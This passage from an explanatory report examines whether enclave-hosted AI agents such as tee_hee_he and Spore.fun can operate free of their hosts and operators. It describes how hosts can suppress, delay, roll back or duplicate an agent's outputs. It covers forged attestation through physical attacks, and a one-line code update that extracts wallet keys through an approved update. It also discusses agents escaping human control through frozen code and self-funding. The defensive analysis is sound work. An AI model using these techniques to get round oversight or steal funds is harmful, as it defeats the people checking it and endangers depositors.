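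VET, the Oxford framework for checking an agent's outputs, rests on similar assumptions. Grigor and colleagues treat the host as fully malicious but unable to break standard cryptography. They don't guarantee availability. The host may suppress or delay any output or proof, and the guarantees cover only the results that somebody eventually receives. The host may also see outputs before anyone else and reorder them.

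Followers can use VET to check that an output came from the declared agent. The agent would be fully independent of the host only if the host also couldn't significantly influence its decisions by covert means, such as timing or suppression. Grigor and colleagues call that goal "aspirational" and leave it to future work.

### Stopping or slowing the agent

Followers will notice if the host switches the machine off. tee_hee_he posted every half hour, so a stop would have been obvious within an hour or so. But its followers couldn't have told why it stopped, because a power cut, a software crash, an unpaid hosting bill and a deliberate shutdown all look the same from outside. A shutdown also makes the money in the wallet unrecoverable if the key was only in memory and no key service can restore it.

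The host can also leave the agent running but give it too little processor time, a slow disk or a poor network connection. Followers who see late posts will probably blame the model or X. The program may be unable to detect the delay if it takes the time from the host's clock. Delay hardly matters for an agent that posts jokes, but a trading agent can lose money by carrying out a good decision too late.

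### Blocking and delaying messages

A host can influence the agent without stopping it by blocking particular messages, but how well it can choose them depends on what it can see. VET allows the control code to run on an ordinary machine, where the host can read every order. An agent in an enclave can encrypt its traffic, so that the host sees only the address at the other end and the size and time of each message. That may be enough to distinguish a call to a model from a trade, but not a purchase from a sale. If the agent's code and prompt are public, the host can run a private copy on the same data and guess what the real agent has decided.

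tee_hee_he's makers left its log open. If posts appeared there before the program sent them to X, whoever ran the machine could have cut the connection to stop any they disliked. The attestation quote can't rule this out. Followers might have noticed a gap in the half-hourly schedule, but they couldn't have known whether the operator or a fault had caused it.

Delays are harder to notice because the message still arrives, and they give the host time to act on information nobody else has. In the RUSSELL episode, a trader bought a token two minutes before Truth Terminal posted about the token's namesake. A host that could read posts early and hold each one for two minutes would have the same chance to trade before every post.

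The host can also delay incoming data. Encryption prevents changes to a price sent by CoinGecko, but the host can deliver the price ten minutes late, and the agent may trade on it as if it were current. Outsiders would see a poor trade but not the delay behind it. The agent can look for a timestamp in the reply but needs a reliable clock to compare it with.

### Choosing which trades reach the market

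Suppose a trading agent signs four orders in a day, each to buy $1,000 worth of a different token. The host can't alter the orders, but it can decide which ones to deliver. The table shows what each purchase would have earned or lost by evening.

| Order | If the host delivers everything | If the host favours the agent | If the host works against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | +$80 | +$80 | Blocked |
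| Token B | −$60 | Blocked | −$60 |
| Token C | +$50 | +$50 | Blocked |
| Token D | −$70 | Blocked | −$70 |
| **Total** | **$0** | **+$130** | **−$130** |

The agent made the same four decisions in each case, and every order that reached the market was genuine. But investors who judge the agent by its results would see a break-even, good or bad trader, depending on the host.

A real host wouldn't know the evening prices in advance, so it couldn't sort the orders this neatly. But it could hold an order for a few minutes to see which way the price moved, and the small advantage from doing this would add up over hundreds of trades.

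A host that owns one of the tokens the agent trades can support that token's price without predicting anything. If the agent signs four orders to buy the token and four to sell it, the host can deliver only the buy orders to the market.

VET's proofs don't prevent the host from blocking an order, as Grigor and colleagues acknowledge. The agent could discover a blocked order by checking its balance on the public ledger, but it would have to report the problem through the same host. If it signs the order again, the host can again choose whether to block it.

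Numbering the orders, like numbering posts, would show outsiders that some were missing, but not what they were or why they never arrived.

### Restarting from an old state

An agent has to save its memory to disk to survive a power cut. The enclave encrypts the file, so the host can't read or edit it, but the host can keep an old version and supply it after a restart, which is called a rollback attack. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rollbaccine* that a program can't detect this attack without further protection, because recovery from an old file looks the same as recovery from an ordinary crash.

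One example is a program that allows ten guesses at a PIN and keeps the count on disk. A host that keeps restoring an earlier count can make unlimited guesses. A spending limit could fail in the same way. If the code allows the agent to spend $500 a day and stores the running total on disk, a host that restores the morning's file lets the agent spend another $500. The host can erase the agent's own record of what it spent, but it can't bring back the money, because the blockchain records the wallet's balance.

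Rollback also lets the host make the agent redo a decision. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer. If the host can tell what the agent has decided and block the message in time, it can restart the agent from the earlier state and let it decide again. Followers see only the decision that the host let through. They might become suspicious if the agent repeated a post or forgot a promise, but language models also do both without interference.

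### Running duplicate copies

The host can also start several copies from the same saved file and use whichever answer it prefers. Wilde and colleagues focused on Intel's SGX, which can't distinguish two copies of the same program on one machine, and both copies can decrypt the same saved data. The researchers expect other enclaves to have similar limits.

The researchers demonstrated the problem on Phala's blockchain network, where a host could run two copies of a program with the same code and address and choose which one answered each request. Users couldn't tell the copies apart, so the host could give them an out-of-date answer. They found related flaws in two other working networks, Ten and the Secret Network, and reported all three to the developers. Of the 29 designs, five were vulnerable to duplicate copies, and one of these was also vulnerable to rollback.

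Running several copies gives the host a large advantage when the program's output is random. If a model recommends the host's favourite token with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent copies recommends it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* at 10% and ten copies, that chance is about 65%.

If the copies start from scratch, each creates its own wallet key, so outsiders can tell them apart. But an operator could launch twenty trading agents, wait six months and advertise only the most successful one. Its attestation quote would be genuine and its trading record accurate, although the record might be mostly luck. Investors can protect themselves by ignoring results from before the operator publicly committed to that agent.

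### Protection against old states and copies

A hardware counter that can only go up is one defence against rollback. The program raises the counter each time it saves its memory and writes the new value into the saved file. If the file contains 41 and the counter is at 42, the file is old and the program does not start. Wilde and colleagues consider these counters impractical because they tend to wear out and most platforms no longer support them.

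If a program detects a rollback and refuses to start, the owner has still stopped it. Chu and colleagues point out that detection turns a rollback into a denial of service. Their system, Rollbaccine, copies data to other machines as the program writes it to disk, so that the program can recover the latest version. This slowed most of their tests by at most 19%. In a simulated mail server that constantly forced data to disk, delays were 2.7 times as long. Most agents write far less often, so the main drawback for them would be needing extra machines.

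People sometimes have good reasons to restore an agent to an earlier state, for instance after a bug has corrupted its memory. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes a system called REBOUND that permits authorised rollbacks and makes them auditable. But the agent's makers would have to decide who can authorise a rollback, and that person would gain some control over the agent.

A program can guard against copies by creating a new signing key at each start and never saving it. Two copies will then have different keys, so users can insist on dealing with only one of them. However, somebody has to track which key is current, and a crash destroys the key, so this is a poor arrangement for a wallet that holds a lot of money.

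### Heartbeats and blockchains

An agent can make interference easier to notice by publishing a signed message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. If a heartbeat is missing, followers know that something is wrong, but not whether the host is to blame. A host could also let the heartbeats through and block everything else, so each heartbeat should include the number of the latest order or post.

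Heartbeats can also limit what an isolated agent does. Wilde and colleagues describe a design called IntegriTEE, in which the enclave regularly sends a heartbeat to a blockchain and answers users' queries only if it receives an acknowledgement. This stops an enclave that has lost contact from giving out-of-date answers, but a network failure will also stop a properly working enclave from answering.

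Grigor and colleagues suggest exposing delays and replayed messages by adding timestamps or values from a public randomness beacon such as Drand, which regularly publishes an unpredictable number. Suppose an agent includes the 12:00 value in an order. Nobody could have known that value earlier, so the agent can't have signed the order before noon. If the order arrives at 12:10, it may be up to ten minutes old, and an exchange that accepts only values no more than a minute old would reject it. The check doesn't depend on the host's clock, but the host can still prevent the trade by delaying the order.

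An agent can also use a blockchain to protect its memory. Each time it saves, it records a hash of the new state on the blockchain, along with the previous state's hash. After a restart, it compares the file from the host with the latest record. If two copies try to continue from the same state, the blockchain accepts only one copy's update.

This method incurs fees and delays. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds and Bitcoin about every ten minutes, so an agent can't record every small change immediately. It also has to look up the latest record over a connection that runs through the host, so Wilde and colleagues require that it reach at least one honest machine on the blockchain's network. Even then, a host could run several copies of the agent, compare their random outputs and choose which one to submit. For programs whose output is random, including most agents built on language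 models, Wilde and colleagues recommend combining the blockchain record with fresh keys.

### Independent hosts

If several unrelated hosts run the same agent, no single host can stop it by switching off a machine. Using several hosts also makes tampering easier to detect. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one honest host that reports a different result is enough to signal a problem. But comparing results works well only if honest copies always produce the same answer, and language models often don't. Running the same large model several times is also expensive.

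Extra hosts make secrets less safe. If five machines each have the wallet key, a thief needs to break into only one. The agent could split the key so that several machines must cooperate to sign a payment, but this is slower and adds network traffic. Hosts in the same country may also have to obey the same court order, and hosts that appear unrelated may have a private agreement that attestation would not reveal.

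### Physical attacks and certified locations

In 2025 researchers published two physical attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which someone with access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment could obtain the keys that sign attestation quotes. They can then forge a quote for a program running outside any enclave and read its secrets. TEE.fail affects Intel's TDX, which tee_hee_he used. Intel (2025) considers such attacks out of scope, and AMD plans no fix, according to its bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to obtain the secret behind the signing keys on AMD's first SEV-SNP processors.

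The industry has responded by certifying who keeps a machine. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that Intel now supplies this statement with its attestation software. Google runs a public registry of its machines, which Flashbots already uses when it checks attestation quotes. Members of an alliance called Proof of Cloud verify machines as witnesses, and zkVerify (2025) reports that they certified five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb in their first ceremony. These certificates help exclude a server in somebody's basement, but followers still have to trust the certified owner and its staff.

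### When the operator is also the host

The host's powers matter most when the host is someone the proof is supposed to exclude. A person who runs a personal assistant on their own computer has no reason to fear the host. But if the makers of a supposedly independent trading agent own its machine, they can block its sales or delay its orders without knowing its wallet key. The agent may meet the definition of operator independence while its makers still influence its results.

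tee_hee_he's makers could switch off its machine, so in this respect they were both operator and host. But Nous Research understates the host's power when it mentions only stopping the machine, because whoever controls it can normally also slow it down or interrupt its network connection at a chosen moment. There is no sign that the makers did either. TEE.fail also became public a year after their experiment, but it means that followers who want to rely on the quote must now trust whoever had physical access to the server.

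Operators who rent a machine may also keep some of these powers. Cloud customers can usually stop and restart their machine from a web page, and many services also let them restore an earlier copy of the disk. A checker should therefore find out who controls the rental account as well as who owns the hardware.

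## Can code be updated or keys recovered without giving control back to humans?

tee_hee_he's makers ran it on a single machine for a week, then had the program print the account's credentials. An agent that manages money for years needs something sturdier, because machines fail and code needs repairs. X may change its interface, or someone may find a bug that lets strangers empty the wallet.

If nobody can change an agent's code, nobody can fix its bugs. Hu and colleagues argue that locking an agent in an enclave can amplify the harm when its decisions are flawed or someone has hacked it. Developers therefore tend to keep the ability to change the code, and Spore.fun's developers patched their agents after launch. But a new version needs the same keys and passwords as the old one, so whoever can approve new code can approve code that reveals those secrets.

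### Keys that outlive the machine

An enclave can encrypt its wallet key and save it to disk, but it can't recover the key from that file if the processor breaks. The 2025 paper *Dstack* explains that on Intel's SGX, the encryption depends on a secret built into that one chip, so no other machine can read the file. A person could keep a spare copy of the wallet key, but then that person could spend the agent's money.

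A third option is to use a key management service. This is a separate program, usually running in its own enclaves, that gives keys only to approved code. It computes each agent's keys from a secret root key and the agent's identifier. The same inputs always produce the same keys, so if the agent's machine fails, a replacement can get them and keep using the old wallet.

dstack's service works like this, according to Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS*:

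1. The agent's enclave starts and produces a quote that covers the hash of its configuration file and the identity of the machine.
2. The service checks the quote against Intel's certificates.
3. The service looks up a contract on Ethereum or on Base, a related blockchain. The contract lists the approved hashes and the approved machines.
4. If the hash and the machine are both on the lists, the service sends the keys over an encrypted connection.

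zkSecurity notes that the enclave records the hash before it receives any keys, so a program can't collect the keys first and identify itself afterwards.

Whether an updated agent keeps its keys depends largely on the identifier used to derive them. If the identifier includes the hash of the code, each version gets different keys, and a new version can't spend the old wallet's money unless the old version transfers it. If the identifier stays the same for the life of the agent, every approved version gets the same wallet. *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, an early draft by Zhou and Yin, included the code's hash in the calculation and treated an update as a change of keys. Oasis's competing design uses a permanent app ID instead. *Dstack* also promises an approved new version full access to the old one's encrypted data. Carrying keys and data over to new versions is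 convenient for developers, but it also makes the right to approve code very valuable.

### One added line

Suppose an operator runs a trading agent on dstack with the default settings. The code is public, outsiders have rebuilt it, and it never reveals the wallet key. The operator could still get the key in an afternoon:

1. The operator adds one line to the program, which writes the wallet key to the log.
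2. The operator builds the new version, which has a new hash, and sends a transaction that adds this hash to the approved list. The operator's own wallet owns the contract, so nobody else has to agree.
3. The operator restarts the agent with the new version. The key service finds a genuine quote and an approved hash, and releases the key.
4. The program prints the key, and the operator copies it from the log.
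5. The operator restarts the agent with the old version, whose hash is still on the list.

The operator can now spend the agent's money at any time, even though every component worked as designed and the agent is running its original code again. A follower who compares the agent's current attestation quote with the published source will find a match.

The only public trace is the extra hash on the blockchain, which shows that the owner approved another version but not what that version did. The operator may never publish its source code. A checker therefore has to account for every hash ever listed, including any the owner has since removed. Even one hash without matching source code undermines the claim that no human has the key.

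Zhou and Yin describe nearly the same scheme, which they call the "Stealthy Deployer Attack". In their version, the operator and the key service arrange the update privately, so it leaves no trace. They argue that requiring several people to sign off wouldn't solve this, and that every change to who may receive keys has to start on the blockchain, where outsiders can see it. dstack follows that principle, which makes the attack visible but doesn't prevent it.

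### dstack and Phala's signers

Each agent on dstack has its own contract. The wallet that deployed the contract is its first owner. The owner can add hashes and machines and can transfer ownership. Phala's servers can read the contract but can't change it, so a Phala employee can't add a hash to an agent's list.

Phala runs a second contract that all its customers on the same blockchain share. It lists the approved operating system images and the machines that make up the key service. Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance* identifies the contract's owner on Base as a Phala-controlled wallet that requires two of three signatures.

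Those signers have more power over an agent than its followers may realise. If two of them approved a doctored operating system, it could report a configuration file from the agent's approved list and collect the agent's keys. They would also need one of the agent's approved machines, which is a small obstacle for Phala because it rents them out. Proof that the agent's makers can't get the keys therefore doesn't rule out Phala getting them. There is no sign that Phala has done this, and the approval of the doctored system would be public.

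The key service also depends on whoever supplies it with the contract's data from the blockchain. Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* acknowledges that false data from a provider could make the service accept unapproved code. Phala recommends querying several independent providers.

Developers can avoid relying on Phala's signers by deploying their own key service and shared contract. But they then decide which key service software to approve, so the agent's followers would be trusting the people the enclave was meant to exclude.

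The service can give every machine either a full copy of its root key or a share of it. With full copies, one surviving machine is enough to recover all the keys, but the root key is easier to steal, and anyone who has it can compute the keys of every agent that uses the service. With shares, a set number of machines must cooperate to recover the keys. *Early Thoughts on Decentralized Root-of-Trust* estimates that a group with shares can lose up to a third of its machines and continue.

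If the root key may have leaked, the service can create a new one and allow a handover period in which agents re-encrypt their files. This protects the files but not the agent's wallet, because the blockchain will always accept transactions signed with a stolen wallet key. The agent has to move its money to a new address before the thief takes it.

### How Lit Protocol approves its updates

Lit Protocol runs a service on dstack. It isn't an AI agent, but it documents its approvals in unusual detail. Two of four signers must approve each new hash. Before signing, they are supposed to confirm that the hash comes from reviewed public code, recompute it themselves, and read the changes since the last version.

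Approval and installation are separate steps. The key service refuses any version installed without approval, and a version the signers have approved changes nothing until someone installs it. Approved changes take effect immediately.

Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends stricter rules for production systems: five to seven signers from at least two organisations, approval by at least two-thirds of them, and a delay of 24 to 72 hours. Lit requires approval from only two of its four signers. Phala's own arrangement on Base meets the two-thirds threshold but has only three signers. All of these protections are optional, and unless the developer sets them up, a single wallet has control and changes take effect immediately.

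Lit also leaves old hashes on the list so that it can quickly return to an earlier version if an update fails. This means that approving a repaired version doesn't retire the broken one. Until the signers remove the old hash in a separate vote, whoever controls installation can reinstall the broken version and use its known security hole to get the keys.

### Oasis ROFL

In Oasis' framework, ROFL, a developer registers an app on the company's Sapphire blockchain with a policy that lists the permitted enclave software. An enclave that matches the policy can register as an instance of the app and request keys. The developer becomes the app's first administrator. Oasis' source code allows only the administrator to change the policy and imposes no delay on changes. The one-line attack therefore works here too if the administrator is a single person who also controls installation.

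The administrator can also remove the app. Oasis' *Manage ROFL Apps* warns that this permanently destroys the app's stored secrets and the seed from which it generates keys. An administrator can therefore make an agent's money inaccessible to everyone without ever having seen the agent's wallet key. The administrator also has a small financial incentive to remove the app, because Oasis returns the registration deposit to them.

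The key service runs in SGX enclaves. According to Oasis' *Key Manager*, these enclaves accept a new policy only if enough of a fixed group of key holders have signed it. The policy determines which enclaves can read keys and which can copy the master secret. If enough key holders colluded, they could admit a version of the service that leaked every customer's keys, much as Phala's signers could.

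The press release *Oasis Protocol Foundation Launches ROFL Mainnet* says that WT3, a trading agent, uses ROFL to manage its keys and make its trades, with $100,000 in starting capital from the Oasis foundation. Oasis' *Multichain Wallet Control for Agents* claims that an agent on ROFL can be "provably in control of its private keys" and keep its access through a hardware failure. The hardware claim is plausible, but the claim about control holds only while the administrator approves nothing that reveals the keys. Anyone considering trusting WT3 with money can look up its administrator and current policy with Oasis' public tools, and should check whether the administrator is one person or a group.

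### NEAR's shade agents

The NEAR blockchain has a design called shade agents, in which the agent never receives its wallet key. A network of machines holds the key in shares. To make a payment, the agent shows a smart contract on NEAR that it is running approved code and requests a signature for that payment. The machines then produce the signature jointly.

The one-line attack fails because the program has no key to print. But a new version of the program could request a signature on a payment that sends everything to the operator. The result for investors is the same. The theft would appear on the public ledger when it happened, though, whereas an operator with a copied key can wait before using it. In the basic setup, the owner of the agent's contract approves the code, so followers need to know who the owner is.

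| Design | Who may approve new code | Who runs the key service | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| dstack | The owner of the agent's contract | Phala, unless the developers run their own | Restarted agents get no keys until it recovers; one machine may be enough, or a set number of them |
| Oasis ROFL | The app's administrator | Enclaves under a policy that a fixed group signs | New enclaves can copy the master secret from one that still works |
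| NEAR shade agents | The owner of the agent's contract | A network of machines with shares of the key | The agent can't sign payments until enough machines return |

### Who should approve an update?

dstack accepts any owner that can send the approval, including a shared wallet or a voting contract. On Oasis, too, the administrator is simply an address. Developers can therefore choose among several rules.

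| Rule | What it shows | Who remains in charge |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator | One wallet approved each version | The administrator |
| Several signers | Enough of the signers agreed | Any group of signers that reaches the threshold |
| Token vote | Enough tokens voted in favour | Whoever has or can buy enough tokens |
| Public delay | No new version received keys before the delay ended | Whoever approves updates, but they must give notice |
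| Approval by the agent | The agent's own key signed the approval | Whoever can influence the agent's decision |
| No updates | The list of approved code can't change | Nobody over the code, though the key service's signers keep their powers |

Requiring several signers is an improvement over having one administrator if the signers are independent of each other. The blockchain shows only their addresses, so it doesn't reveal whether, for example, all four work for the same company. Signers also have to read the code, since one who approves a 32-byte hash on a colleague's word adds no protection. If too many keys are lost, nobody can approve anything, so Phala advises the remaining signers to replace a lost key at once.

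If token holders vote on code updates, buying control of the agent can cost much less than its wallet holds. Suppose an agent has $5 million in its wallet, and all of its tokens together are worth $8 million. If holders of 10% of the tokens vote against a malicious update, someone with slightly more than 10% can pass it. Those tokens cost about $800,000 at the current price. Buying them would push the price up, and a minimum turnout would raise the cost further, but the $5 million in the wallet leaves a large margin. The operator often doesn't need to buy any tokens because it kept a share at launch.

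Letting the agent approve its own updates seems closest to independence. The developers could make the agent's own wallet the owner of its contract, so that no human could approve an update directly. The agent would then have to judge code, and an operator could test arguments on a private copy until one made the model accept the one-line change. The arrangement also fails if a bug stops the program from running, because the program then can't approve the repair.

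### When does a public delay help?

A delay, or timelock, is a contract that holds an approved change for a fixed time before anyone can put it into effect. It gives outsiders a chance to leave. For someone who has deposited money with an agent, the delay is long enough if

time to notice + time to check + time to withdraw < delay

Suppose the delay is 48 hours. If a depositor gets an automatic alert within an hour, a skilled volunteer takes a day to rebuild and read the new version, and a withdrawal takes ten minutes, the depositor gets out with most of a day to spare. But if the agent pays out only once a week, the delay is too short to help most depositors, however quickly they notice the update. Depositors can save time by leaving whenever a hash appears without published source code, without waiting for a review.

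People who hold the agent's token are in a worse position than depositors, who can take back a share of the fund. Token holders have to find a buyer, and buyers will have seen the same alert. The first few to sell may get a fair price. People who told the agent something private can't withdraw it unless the current version deletes data on request.

The agent can't block an update, because the key service will give the wallet key to the new version when the delay ends. The developers could program the old version to watch the contract and return all deposits as soon as someone proposes an update. That would protect depositors who missed the proposal, but it would also let anyone with the right to propose an update close the fund. The agent can't protect its X account this way, because the new version will read the password from the same encrypted disk.

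A delay also slows good changes. If a repair is public for two days before it takes effect, anyone who reads it can learn about the security hole and exploit it before then. Withdrawing approval from a dangerous version takes just as long. Phala says it deliberately lets nobody skip the delay, even in an emergency. An emergency exception would speed up repairs, but the operator could call the one-line change an emergency. A safer exception would let someone stop the agent immediately but not change it, though that person would then have the power to shut it down.

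The delay has to cover every route to the keys. Changes to the length of the delay must wait, as they do in Phala's version, or the signers could first reduce it to zero. Ownership transfers must wait too. The agent's contract on dstack is a proxy, which passes each request to a second contract containing the rules. Anyone who can point the proxy at different rules can remove the list of approved hashes altogether, so that change must wait too. A delay on the agent's own contract does not slow down Phala's signers, who use a different contract.

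### An agent whose rules nobody can change

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes an agent that runs under permanent rules on a test network of the blockchain Solana. The agent is a tiny neural network with 416 weights, not a language model. A standard function, HKDF, derives the weights from the agent's private key by stretching it into a long string of random-looking numbers. Suzuki never trained the neural network, so it has no useful skill. The purpose was to tie an agent's identity to the neural network that does its computing.

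When the agent registers, its host computer produces a zero-knowledge proof that the public key and a hash of the weights both come from the same private key. For every later step, programs on Solana check that the network ran with the registered weights, that it continued from the last recorded state, and that the private key signed the result. If an operator swaps in other weights, the programs reject the step. In the main test, the agent ran for 2.36 days. The host had to resume it twice, and the programs rejected none of its steps.

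Solana normally lets a program's deployer replace its code, so at first Suzuki could have removed these checks. On 2 August 2026 Suzuki irreversibly set the upgrade authority of all the current programs to "none". Anyone can confirm this on the network, and it is good evidence that nobody, including Suzuki, can change the rules through an update.

This is not evidence that the agent is free of its operator. The private key sits unencrypted on one computer, and Suzuki grants that an operator with the key can act as the agent. The operator can also stop the agent by not submitting any more steps. The operator pays the network's fees and, in these tests, held another key that must sign the data the agent receives about its environment. The test network's managers may reset it, and its coins have no value.

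If somebody steals the agent's private key, the agent can't replace it. Deriving a new key from the old one doesn't help, because the thief can derive it too. Suzuki suggests that a later design could name a recovery key at registration, or give a group the right to move the agent to a new key. Either option would give humans a way to regain control of the agent.

In an extended version of the agent, the frozen rules do prevent someone with the stolen key from paying the agent's money to themselves, which they could do with a normal wallet. The money sits in an account that belongs to the program, and the program has no instruction for withdrawals. It only deducts a running cost at each step, so the key holder could still use up the balance by running the agent.

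Nobody can change the rules for Suzuki's agent, but its operator has its private key. tee_hee_he's makers were locked out of its accounts, but only for a week. Suzuki proposes combining the two approaches by moving that key into an enclave, and cites tee_hee_he as a demonstration.

### Giving up updates on dstack or Oasis

An operator on dstack can end updates by transferring the agent's contract to an address that nobody can use. Phala's *Multisig Governance* warns against doing this by accident, because the owner can never update the app again. OpenZeppelin's *Access Control* describes a function, found in many Ethereum contracts, for giving up ownership deliberately. In the Oasis source code, the administrator field is optional, so an update that leaves it empty should mean that nobody can change or remove the app again.

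Before giving up control, the operator must remove the hash of any old version with a known vulnerability from the approved list, since nobody can remove it later. Choosing which machines to allow is harder. If the list names only one machine, the agent is lost when that machine fails, because no owner remains to add another. If the operator allows any machine, a stranger could run the approved code on their own server and try to extract the keys with a physical attack such as TEE.fail. Naming a dozen machines at different companies would be a reasonable compromise, though they will all wear out eventually.

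Even then, the agent depends on the key service. If Phala withdrew its approval of the operating system image that the agent uses, perhaps because of a security flaw, the agent would get no keys at its next restart. It no longer has an owner who could approve a version with a newer image.

### Freezing only part of an agent

Developers could split the agent into two programs. The first, which nobody could update, would hold the wallet key and enforce fixed rules such as a daily spending limit and a list of permitted exchanges. The second, which developers could update, would write the prompts, call the model and send payment requests to the first. New versions of the second program could not read the key, provided the first had its own identity with the key service. If the two shared an identity, an approved update to the second would receive the same keys.

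This design would let developers repair most bugs and replace a retired model without being able to take the wallet. They could still steer the agent's trades within the limits through an update, so investors would be better protected against theft than against favouritism. A bug in the small program would be permanent, which is a good reason to keep it short.

Simple rules work less well for an X account than for payments. A rule can check a payment against a limit, but no simple rule can distinguish the agent's own posts from those a developer wrote into the latest update. Followers would still need to know who can approve new code.

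## Can an agent pay for its own hosting?

Even if nobody can change an agent's code, the agent stops running when its bills go unpaid. Somebody has to rent the machine and buy the model calls, and that person can shut the agent down by stopping payment. They can also tell the agent that next month's rent depends on what it posts. An attestation quote identifies the program but not the customer who rents the machine, so it doesn't show who has this control.

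If the agent earned enough to pay these bills itself, its operator would lose this power. Several projects have promised such agents since late 2024, and some have now run long enough to compare the promises with the results.

### How long the money lasts

The basic sum is

months of survival = balance ÷ (monthly cost − monthly income)

If income equals or exceeds cost, the agent can go on indefinitely.

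Small enclaves are cheap to rent. Phala's *Instance Types* lists its smallest TDX machine at $0.058 an hour, or about $42 a month, plus $2 a month for the smallest disk. SCRT Labs' *Simple, Transparent Pricing* lists a machine of the same size, disk included, for about $22 a month. SCRT Labs also offers the open model DeepSeek-R1 at $0.50 per million tokens of input and $2 per million tokens of output (tokens here are pieces of words, not cryptocurrency). At those prices, an agent that posts every half hour, as tee_hee_he did, and uses 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per post would spend less than $7 a month on model calls.

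Agents that do more than post cost much more to run. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) eventually allowed each of its agents $15 a day. An agent that runs its own large model needs a GPU, and Phala's *Simple, transparent pricing* lists GPUs from $2.56 an hour.

| Agent | Monthly cost | How long $600 lasts without income |
|---|---|---|
| Posts every half hour, SCRT Labs machine | $28 | 21 months |
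| Posts every half hour, Phala machine | $51 | 12 months |
| Spends $15 a day on model calls, Phala machine | $501 | 5 weeks |
| Runs its own model on a rented GPU | $1,869 | 10 days |

The GPU price requires a six-month commitment of about $11,200, so an agent with $600 couldn't rent the GPU on those terms. The table also leaves out access to X, transaction fees and failed calls.

A small income lets the cheap agents run much longer. If the agent in the second row earned $25 a month, its $600 would last almost two years. But this calculation assumes that money arrives evenly and keeps its value. An agent that saves in a volatile cryptocurrency can lose half the value of its balance in a week, and one with irregular income can run out of money between payments.

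Hu and Fangting (2026) point out in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that an agent on a blockchain only freezes when it can't pay for its next transaction, and anyone can revive it by adding money to its wallet, even decades later. An agent in a rented enclave is more fragile. Phala charges for the disk even while the machine is stopped, until the customer deletes the machine. After that, adding money to the agent's wallet won't restore its memory unless a copy exists somewhere else.

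### Spore.fun's rules

The best-known attempt at a self-funding enclave agent is Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong, the founder of Phala, and his team launched on 25 December 2024. In his launch statement (Tong, 2024, *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?*), he promised agents that would survive, reproduce and adapt "completely free from human intervention", and warned people not to invest lightly. 0xjs lists the project's "Ten Commandments", which include the rules that only AI may create AI, that an AI must create its own wealth, and that failure means self-destruction.

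Hu and Rong describe the life of an agent as follows:

1. The agent starts in an enclave on Phala's network, runs on the ElizaOS toolkit, and generates its own X credentials there.
2. It issues a memecoin on the marketplace Pump.fun and promotes it on X.
3. It pays Phala for the enclave out of the money the coin brings in.
4. If the coin's total value reaches $500,000, the program creates a wallet and a coin for a child. The child gets a copy of the parent's settings with random changes, for example to how often it posts.
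5. If the coin doesn't reach $500,000 in a set time, such as 14 days, the agent deletes itself and any money left goes to a common treasury.

The $500,000 threshold is the price of one coin multiplied by the number of coins. The original agent's coin, SPORE, has a supply of one billion, so it reaches the threshold at a twentieth of a cent per coin. None of that $500,000 has to be in the agent's wallet, so the threshold is a poor test of whether the agent can pay for its hosting.

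The money comes from people who buy the coins, and some of it goes to Phala as rent, so the result isn't the "closed-loop economy" that Phala describes. A small machine rents for about $44 a month, so the rent from a dozen agents would hardly have mattered to the company, though the publicity may have.

### Five generations

Hu and Rong followed the project from January to April 2025. They collected the original agent's 17,214 posts and traced the agents' coins and payments on the Solana blockchain. They also interviewed two core developers for an hour each. The posts and the blockchain are public, but much of the account of what went wrong comes from the developers.

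The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The third generation had six agents, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants had stopped running. The original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet and a coin worth $1.1 million in total.

Much of the trouble came from automated buyers, known as snipers. On Pump.fun the price of a new coin rises with each purchase, so the earliest buyers pay least. Snipers watched the ledger for the wallets that paid for the children's launches and bought the first coins in the same block as the launch. This left ordinary buyers with higher prices and the new agent with little money in its market. Hu and Rong write that this "wiped out" the first generation, but the original agent survived, so they may mean its first attempts to launch children.

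The developers wrote a patch that spread each launch over seven candidate coins and kept the one that snipers had affected least. This hurt genuine buyers of the other six, who complained. A second patch had the agent launch coins at random times, abandon any that attracted suspicious early purchases, and publish a coin's address only when the buying looked natural.

Other people attacked the agents' memory. The program stored every reply and mention it received and used them to write new posts. Trolls discovered that they could get the agent to use an insult by repeating it.

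Adam and Eve had identical code, but when a developer proposed adding "community DNA" to their children, Adam posted that it wanted no human-interaction features in its line, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong call this "emergent self-determination". This is weak evidence, because there were only two agents and language models often give different answers to the same question by chance. A human, Tong, then wrote the rules for the agents' descendants based on the two answers. Adam's would launch without protection from snipers, while Eve's would accept proposals from humans and divide their treasury into fixed portions.

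### Patches and a kill switch

The developers could patch the agents after launch, so if the agents kept their wallets through an update, the developers could have tried the one-line attack on the wallet keys. There is no evidence that the developers tried this.

They could also terminate any agent at will with a kill switch, according to Hu and Rong. Two of the four claims behind the word "autonomous" were therefore false for Spore.fun, because humans could change its agents and stop them. The enclaves may still have prevented anyone from posting in an agent's name between updates.

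Hu and Rong worry mainly that each patch made the experiment a less pure test of evolution, and they ask whether the agents lived in the wild or in a "digital terrarium". The patches mattered more directly to people who bought ADAM or EVE, because the developers' choice of launch method helped decide which child agents got enough money to survive.

Hu and Rong report that self-funding worked as designed, with the coins paying for computing, but they give no figures for the rent each agent paid. The original agent's balance of $114,072 would last 19 years if rent were $500 a month.

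### Spore.fun in 2026

The original agent stopped posting on X about eight months later, in January 2026, according to Solana Compass' *SPORE (SPORE) Coin Price*. CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price* showed less than seven cents of trading in the agent's coin on 27 November 2026 and a total value of $61,630, down 99.92% from its peak of about $81 million on 1 January 2025.

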